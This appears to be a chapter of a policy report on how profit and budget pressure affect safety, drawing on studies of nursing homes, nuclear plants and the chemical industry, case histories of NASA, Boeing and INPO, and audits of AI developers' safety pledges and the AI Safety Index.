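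Most American nursing homes are already run for profit, so the researchers could compare private equity with ordinary for-profit ownership, as Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains. They also followed the same homes before and after a sale. But the homes admitted healthier patients under private equity, so a plain comparison of death rates would have made the new owners look safer than they were. To correct for this, the researchers used how far patients lived from each nursing home. People tend to choose a home nearby, but distance should have little other effect on whether they survive.

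With this correction, private equity ownership raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by 11%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would have died anyway, 111 would die under private equity ownership. Gupta and colleagues also found fewer nurses and poorer compliance with care standards, which help explain the increase. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase and 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

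The 11% figure strictly applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it may be wrong for others. In an account by Knowledge at Wharton, Gupta describes the effects as nuanced, with harm to a subset of patients. A buyout also brings new debts, managers and fees at once, so the study can't separate the harm caused by the pursuit of profit from harm with other causes, such as bad management.

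Private equity ownership doesn't always make safety worse. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which worker safety improved during the two years after private equity firms bought listed companies. The new owners no longer had to satisfy analysts every quarter, and they had reason to want a clean safety record because the next buyer would inspect it. A buyer can easily read an injury log, but it is much harder to tell from a nursing home's records whether a frail patient would have lived with better care.

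In the American nuclear industry, a similar change of ownership did no measurable harm to safety. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all the power reactors and could charge prices that covered their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half the reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing how safety changed at the sold reactors and at those the utilities kept over the same years. For example, if unplanned shutdowns had fallen from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, Hausman would have attributed the extra fall of 2 to the sales.

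Hausman found that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Electricity generation rose at the same time, by 10 percentage points according to earlier research by Davis and Wolfram, so the safety improvements did not come from running the reactors less. However, she describes her estimates as noisy because unsafe events are infrequent.

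Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side found that it got worse. This does not prove that the sales were harmless, since noisy data could hide a small deterioration.

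### Why reactors and nursing homes differ

A reactor owner loses money every day the reactor is off. At a hypothetical price of $30 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would sell $720,000 of electricity a day, and most of its costs continue when it stops. Good maintenance therefore protects revenue as well as the public. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose from a shutdown, which may be why reactor sales strengthened the incentive to avoid shutdowns. A nursing home, by contrast, saves money on every nurse it doesn't employ, and if a patient dies, it can usually fill the bed again.

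The nuclear safety regulator kept its power to close unsafe plants after the sales. Hausman thinks her result depends heavily on this power, because it turns a safety problem into a financial one. The industry also has a peer-review institute, which Wolak and Taylor credit with close monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

The third difference is experience. Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, while some of the buyers assembled large fleets and could apply what they learned at one plant to the rest. The result is therefore harder to interpret, because the sales changed the owners' skill as well as their incentives. A profit-seeking owner with a single reactor and no experience might have done worse.

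The result may not hold everywhere. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the analysis to reactors around the world and found that the effects of electricity reform on their reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. These findings concern reliability rather than safety, but they are relevant to Hausman's explanation, which depends on owners wanting both. She also warns that the incentive could disappear at a plant about to close, because its owner has no future profits to protect. Concern for reputation can weaken for the same reason when a company stops expecting a long future.

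### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded later that decade by adopting Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accident prevention and communication with neighbours. Members had to commit to the codes, but for more than a decade the programme did not require outside auditors to check compliance.

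King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with other chemical companies. The data were the toxic releases that about 3,600 American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself unless it can punish members who ignore the rules. But companies chose whether to join, so if those whose pollution was hard to reduce were keener to sign up, members could appear to do worse even if the code helped them.

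*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, from the kind of company that joins. It followed 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of that decline. A possible explanation is that membership reassured regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the company. The estimate depends on how well the statistical correction works, and plants calculate many of their own emissions, but two studies with different methods found no benefit.

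The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. An explosion can destroy a plant and stop production, so a company has its own reasons to follow good advice on preventing one. Pollution within legal limits costs the company little and mostly harms people outside the plant. On this reading, the code worked where members already had something to gain from it, but failed where it required them to give something up.

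In the 2000s, the trade association changed the programme to require independent auditors to certify members' management systems. Certification makes decoupling harder, but a plant can have certified procedures for managing its emissions without reducing them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution estimates end in 2001, so they are evidence against the uncertified programme but don't show whether certification made it more effective.

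### Who pays for a failure, and who checks

These studies disagree much less once we account for whether a safety failure quickly costs the company money and whether anyone outside the company can detect it and act.

| Setting | Cost of a failure to the company | Outside check | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies just meeting earnings forecasts | Mostly delayed and hard to see | Varies with unions, insurers and customers | Worse, but less so where the checks are strong |
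| Nursing homes under private equity | Probably low | Inspectors, who did not prevent poorer compliance | Worse |
| Small airlines with low profits | High, but money is short | Regulator, perhaps less attentive to small airlines | Worse |
| Large airlines with low profits | High | Regulator, perhaps more attentive | No clear change in accidents |
| Reactors sold to competitive companies | High and immediate | Regulator that can close the plant | No measurable harm |
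| Responsible Care, pollution | Low | None required by the code before certification | Worse |
| Responsible Care, accidents | High | Little required by the code for most of its early life | Better |

Neither expensive accidents nor inspections are enough by themselves to maintain safety. A crash is extremely expensive for an airline, yet the small airlines in Rose's study had more accidents after financially poor years, perhaps because they couldn't afford the spending that would have prevented them. Nursing homes complied less with care standards after a buyout even though they were inspected, so inspections also have to make neglect cost the owner more than it saves.

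Safety oversight may also need to come from outside the company. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found in 2020 that workplaces within easy reach of headquarters normally break fewer rules than distant ones, but break more when managers are under pressure to meet a forecast. Supervisors who share the target can pass that pressure on to the workplaces they oversee.

This pattern is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is not established. It rests on only a handful of studies, and a rule that fits so few results is easy to find once they are known. Caskey and Ozel provide the best support. They compared companies under similar pressure and found fewer injuries where injuries were more expensive or where workers had stronger representation. Their comparison doesn't depend on treating industries as different as nuclear power and nursing homes as alike.

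### Disasters too rare to count

The pattern is harder to apply to the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent, because statistical studies need events to count. Even airline accidents were almost too rare for Rose's purposes. Suppose five AI developers each run a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is about 5%, or about 10% if competition doubles the yearly risk. In both cases, the most likely outcome is ten years without a catastrophe, and nobody could tell from that record whether the danger had doubled.

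Researchers get round this by counting smaller events. Hausman says that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe can't be measured directly, and she presumes that it rises and falls with the unsafe events in her data. This is plausible for reactors, where many accidents begin with an ordinary malfunction. The same kind of presumption can fail elsewhere. Under the Responsible Care programme, for example, the estimates for pollution and accidents moved in opposite directions. An AI developer could likewise reduce the number of harmful answers its customers complain about while its models became more useful to someone building a weapon.

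The incentive that seems to have protected the reactors also weakens as the potential disaster gets bigger. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that does $2 trillion of damage costs the owners of a $10 billion company no more than one that does $20 billion. Hausman makes a similar point about limited liability and concludes that nuclear plants will always need strict regulation.

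## Case histories of safety institutions outside AI

Catastrophes are too rare to study statistically, so much of what we know about how organisations come to risk them is from the official inquiries that follow. NASA, Boeing and the American nuclear industry have all left records that cover decades. NASA's is especially useful because the agency has no shareholders, so its record shows what happens to safety when the pressure comes from other sources.

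### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, failed. Engineers had found seals damaged by hot gas after earlier flights, and NASA kept flying the shuttle even though the design permitted no such damage.

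In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) describes how engineers and managers came to accept damage that the space shuttle's design ruled out, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and came back. When the next damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original design. If engineers accepted 20% more damage at each review (an invented figure), ten reviews would raise the limit sixfold, and no single review would look reckless.

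The official inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, reviewed this history. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers got a strong warning in January 1985, when a shuttle flew after three exceptionally cold nights and gas burned past the first seal and reached the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affects the seals, but the work had low priority because such cold was unlikely to return to Florida.

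On a 34-person conference call the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton-Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. They had no measurements to prove their case. NASA normally expected engineers to show that a launch was safe, but on this call they had to show that it was unsafe. After two and a half hours, the call ended with a decision to launch.

According to Newswise, Vaughan does not blame the accident on deliberate wrongdoing or broken safety rules. Managers held the reviews and recorded their reasons, so they reinterpreted the rules rather than openly breaking them.

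### NASA's reforms and their reversal

After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency and fly the shuttle only as often as its resources allowed. NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed, and moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters so that the rival space centres would share information about problems. It also created the safety office, but did not give it the authority the commission had wanted. Each centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

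The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how NASA undid these reforms. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle's budget by 3 to 5% a year, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to Challenger with too many inspections. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell by 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 1995 an advisory committee declared the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended a smaller safety organisation, "without reducing safety". The next year NASA moved control of the programme back to Johnson Space Center. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, objected that this restored the structure that had failed before Challenger, and resigned when he lost the argument.

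NASA made many changes, each with a respectable reason, without ever announcing that it was giving up the reforms. In Rasmussen's account of drift, safety declines in this way. NASA also corrected some of the changes. By 2000 its leaders accepted that they had cut too many staff, stopped the cuts short of their target and began hiring again.

NASA had no profit motive, but it depended on the White House and Congress for money, and it had promised a space station that it could not build within its budget. From 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any overspending on the station come out of the budget for human space flight, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. The shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. The White House later made the station's full completion depend on whether NASA could control costs and keep to its schedule. Managers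 came to treat meeting the 19 February 2004 launch date for Node 2, a section of the station, as a test of the agency's credibility. A non-profit AI laboratory that relied on one large donor, or on a government contract with a deadline, could come under similar pressure.

The shuttle programme involved some profit motive, because in 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a private company that kept 35% of any savings it made, provided it first met safety conditions. The board found no evidence that combining the contracts had by itself added technical risk, although the change had made communication harder.

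### The same pattern in Columbia

Foam insulation had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for years. The design did not allow for this, but NASA gradually came to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the event as less serious than earlier ones and let the deadline for a remedy slip until after two more flights. On the second of these, in January 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch.

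Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels, then told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without explaining how. The engineers again had to prove there was danger, but without the pictures that could have shown it. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

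Schedule pressure did not override every safety concern. In the same years, NASA grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts that engineers had classed as serious. The foam was no longer classed as serious, so it could not delay a launch. This suggests that pressure does the most damage to judgements about which problems are serious, and that an organisation can respond well to every danger it recognises and still miss a critical one.

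NASA also read too much into its 87 successful missions between the two accidents. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put the chance of losing a shuttle at between 1% and 3% per flight. At 2%, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is 17%. If the shuttle had become five times safer, as a senior NASA official told Congress in 2001, the chance would be 71%. The run was therefore some evidence for the official's claim, but far too little to rule out the older estimate. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights, a loss rate of 1.8%.

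Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that draws the parallel between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the parallel is less independent of her theory than it looks. The staff cuts, the reversed management changes and the treatment of the foam are on record whether or not her explanation is right. It is less clear how much the cuts contributed. The board saw no straightforward answer to whether tight budgets had threatened safety, and noted that a 1994 analysis had described the early cuts as healthy.

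### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing, a shareholder-owned company, competed closely with Airbus. After Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient A320 in late 2010, Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of spending years on a new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, approved the resulting 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157. Congressional investigators identified production pressure and a culture of concealment among the causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote the full account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

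Boeing had a clear commercial motive to avoid simulator training for 737 MAX pilots. Simulator sessions are expensive for airlines, so Boeing promised that pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to the MAX without them. It agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if regulators required simulator training. In 2017 it also talked Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that later had the first MAX crash, out of asking for such training.

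That promise affected how Boeing presented the aircraft's new flight-control software. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added a system called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading set it off in both crashes. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing described it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and later left it out of the pilots' manual. It also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

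The FAA might have caught this, but it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Delegation reduces the staff the regulator needs and saves the manufacturer time, but it leaves the inspectors dependent on the company for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did this work reported possible undue pressure. Several employees in this role knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and none of them reported it to the FAA.

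After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars. This complicates the pattern in the statistical studies, where safety held up better if failures were expensive. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid a crash, but the prospect of an expensive failure protects safety only if the people making decisions believe it could happen. The danger from MCAS looked tiny on Boeing's own assumptions, while a discount for Southwest was a definite sum in a contract.

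Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification in 2020. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without four bolts. Because the failure was in manufacturing rather than design, it doesn't show that the new certification rules had failed. But it does show that Boeing still lacked adequate control over work in its factory after two crashes and a worldwide grounding.

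The FAA responded by capping production of the MAX at 38 a month. In the autumn of 2025 it raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final safety approvals of individual aircraft, which the FAA had taken over after the crashes. That November a judge dismissed the criminal case over the crashes at the government's request. These steps may be a fair response to better work by Boeing, but NASA's history is a reason to watch whether the remaining checks weaken as memories of the accidents fade.

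### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of self-regulation that lasted. The companies that owned America's reactors founded it in 1979 to inspect one another's plants, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March. They gave it its own technical staff and significant authority over operations and training, according to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. The standard history is *Hostages of Each Other*, for which Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews. He describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a surprisingly successful transformation afterwards.

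INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. Around 2011 they visited 66 sites with 104 reactors every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Each plant receives a numerical grade. INPO's president shows the grades to the industry's assembled chief executives, so an executive whose plant did badly has its grade shown in front of his peers. Ellis, a former head of INPO, says INPO also uses insurance rates to hold members to account, since a poor grade can make a plant more expensive to insure. The grades help solve the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because they give chief executives a figure for safety alongside the one for output.

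At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the regulator closed the plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant. INPO then sent the board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. William Reilly, who co-chaired the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, likewise wanted an oil-drilling version of INPO to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports.

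The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has lasted more than 45 years mainly because reactor owners suffer from each other's accidents. A meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every plant and bring new rules for them all. Federal law also requires owners to pay well over $100 million per reactor towards the cost of a very large accident. Members could admit weaknesses to each other with little commercial risk, because most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO and could not lose customers to each other. INPO nevertheless survived when many reactors were later sold to competing companies, a change Hausman studied.

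American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. That record isn't all due to INPO, because regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements that learned to find faults in individual plants, and argues that Congress began to weaken enforcement in the 1990s. There was also a serious near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks, and its own inspector general found that it did so partly to save the company money.

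Critics also object to INPO's secrecy. It doesn't publish its grades or inspection reports, on the grounds that staff will speak more frankly in private. People who live near a reactor therefore can't find out whether other operators consider it badly run. An anti-nuclear group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. Outsiders also can't check whether low grades lead to improvements, which makes INPO itself harder to judge. Devanney, by contrast, calls INPO bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and complains that nothing in its design weighs the cost of safety measures against their benefits.

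### Who pays, who inspects and who can punish

| Organisation | Who else pays for its failure | Who can inspect | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Astronauts and taxpayers | Its own safety staff, and outside panels that could only advise | The White House and Congress, which were also demanding savings |
| Boeing | Passengers, airlines and suppliers, while Airbus may gain orders | The FAA, partly through Boeing's employees | The FAA and the courts |
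| Reactor owners | Every other reactor owner, as well as the public | INPO and the NRC | The NRC, insurers and fellow chief executives |

NASA's standing safety panel objected in 1995 that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency", but the panel could not stop a launch. The FAA had the power to refuse approval of Boeing's 737 MAX but did not know what some Boeing employees knew. The nuclear industry came closer to combining knowledge with power. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations understood the plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close them, and neither organisation reported to the managers whose work it judged.

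AI developers are in a position partly like the nuclear industry's, because a disaster caused by one could bring strict rules for all. But a smaller failure might just send that developer's customers to a rival, which gives competitors less reason to help each other. Every developer also has secrets it would not want a rival's engineers to see. And the threat behind any peer inspection would be weaker under a law such as California's, which relies on fines, than under a regulator that can shut a plant.

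### The limits of famous cases

Investigators wrote about NASA and Boeing because people died, and scholars wrote about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because it seemed to work, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often safety institutions fail. The evidence on companies' promises about their social missions is skewed in a similar way, because a public fight like the one between Ben & Jerry's and its owner attracts far more attention than a promise that a company keeps.

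Hindsight makes it harder to tell whether normalisation, in which an organisation learns to live with a known risk, predicts disaster. After an accident, investigators search the records for the fault that caused it and find the people who accepted it. NASA flew with many other known faults, and most never hurt anyone. To test the link, we would need to know how many normalised risks turned out to be harmless, and inquiries rarely count those.

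Comparisons within a single organisation are more reliable than comparisons between organisations, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Although each is only one example, NASA's different treatment of the wiring and the foam supports the claim that classification matters, and events at Peach Bottom support the claim that peer pressure needs a regulator's backing.

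## Audits of AI developers against their public pledges

An audit can cover ordinary promises as well as famous failures, unlike a case history. The auditor takes a list of pledges and counts how many each signatory has kept. Few AI developers let outsiders inspect them, so most of these audits rely on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Turning a pledge into a score

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

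- test their models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- protect model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang and colleagues answered their 30 yes-or-no questions for all sixteen companies, giving 480 answers. They used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and left out press reports and leaks. Two researchers scored every question separately and supplied a quotation to justify each score. They agreed on 363 answers, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because about half the final answers were "yes" and two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

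The researchers scored companies on the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. A company earned one point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection earned the point because both included trust and safety assessments in their launch preparations and let the teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other fourteen companies, including OpenAI, did not earn it. Each point was worth one-thirtieth of the total, or 3.3 percentage points.

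More companies would probably have passed if the researchers had asked only whether a company named a team. They were more generous with "protecting children", another promise in the same commitment. Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, because the researchers had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. So a vague pledge isn't always easy to pass, and the number of companies that pass depends a lot on the criteria the researchers choose.

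### Results for the White House commitments

OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract and 53% in another version of the paper.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points out of three. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds the average could not exceed 21%.) It is hard to know how much of this is bad security and how much is silence, because the audit credits only what companies publish, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some disclosure seems possible, though, since for each of the three questions at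 least one company had published enough to pass.

Companies did best where disclosure also served their business. All sixteen reported what their models can do, information that can also help sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government, and half the companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Similarly, Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, worked better on accidents that cost members money than on pollution that mostly harmed other people.

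The totals also depend on how many questions the researchers attached to each commitment. Public reporting had seven questions and weight security had three, so a company could earn more than twice as many points for publishing documents as for protecting its model weights. Companies averaged 92% on the four questions about labelling sound and images, partly because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Several companies scored only 11 points in total, and four automatic points would be more than a third of that score.

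### Why the first signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against about 45% for the eight that signed in September. The later group still had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so the two-month difference can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The White House had started with the leading developers and written promises about the most powerful models. Some of the later signatories largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

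Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, may also explain the difference in scores. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. But all six were also among the first seven signatories, so the data can't separate the effect of membership from that of signing early. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, although Inflection is unusual because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

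These audits don't show that the commitments changed what companies did, because the researchers didn't score companies before they signed or developers that never signed. The studies of Responsible Care made both comparisons.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies by expert judgement instead of fixed criteria. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas, and added survey responses from five of them. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.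 It published this fourth edition in July 2026 and still lists it as the current one.

The table shows the results alongside the previous year's scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A score of 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
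| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers thought even the best attempts were inadequate.

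They also found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or removed earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's overall score hardly moved in the year it gave up its pause commitment, and it kept the best grade for its safety framework. A score averaged over 37 indicators can stay almost the same when a company drops a single promise, even the one that would have cost it most to keep, so checking whether commitments survive requires tracking each one separately.

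Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since called for a different kind of pause. Each endorsed the option of slowing or halting frontier development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. This resembles a conditional commitment, but the companies did not say what would trigger the pause or who would decide that it had begun, so auditors cannot yet score it.

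### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries, so it is not a neutral examiner. When it released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Some indicators reflect the institute's views more than the companies' promises, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and whether it completed the institute's own survey. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two harsh reviewers lowered the averages.

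This matters a lot for a grade such as D+ for existential safety, which is a judgement about plans for machines that don't exist yet, but less for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. Mistral releases its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can build in the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models independently. It added that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection has some merit. For instance, one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral had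 promised to do.

### Measuring change over time

Wang and colleagues' study covers a single date, so it can't show whether companies kept their promises better or worse over time. Repeated measurements are also hard to interpret, because the trend in the index depends on the starting date, and the indicators and reviewers changed between editions. Between July 2025 and July 2026, six of the seven companies in both editions improved their scores. Between December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta's grade rose, and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

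Scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other American universities, are also hard to compare. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2025 edition added new questions and new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open. For example, if ten companies averaged 58 and four newcomers averaged 20, the overall average would drop to 47 without any company becoming more secretive. A company's rank also depends heavily on what the auditor asks. IBM came top of the index with 95 points, although Wang and colleagues had put it in the middle of their table with 53%.

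### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The promise was easy to check, and most of them kept it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the two weeks before the summit, so the deadline probably had some effect. xAI met the deadline with a draft and published the finished version in August 2025.

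Two of the four signatories that had no framework at the end of 2025, Z.ai and Mistral, appear in the 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai still had none about sixteen months after the deadline, and the institute's reviewers advised Mistral to publish a full framework.

Besides publishing a framework, the signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The reviewers found nothing in xAI's procedures that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release. A company can therefore publish a framework without keeping the rest of its promise. The weakened pause commitments raise the same doubt about the four leading companies, since a policy of continuing because rivals have done so is hard to reconcile with what they signed in Seoul.

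Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was honouring them. The commitments include public transparency about how companies assess risk, but set no deadline for providing it after a release. The critics had a good argument about the purpose of the pledge, since a safety report is most useful before millions of people have the model, but Google could still say that it had broken no specific rule.

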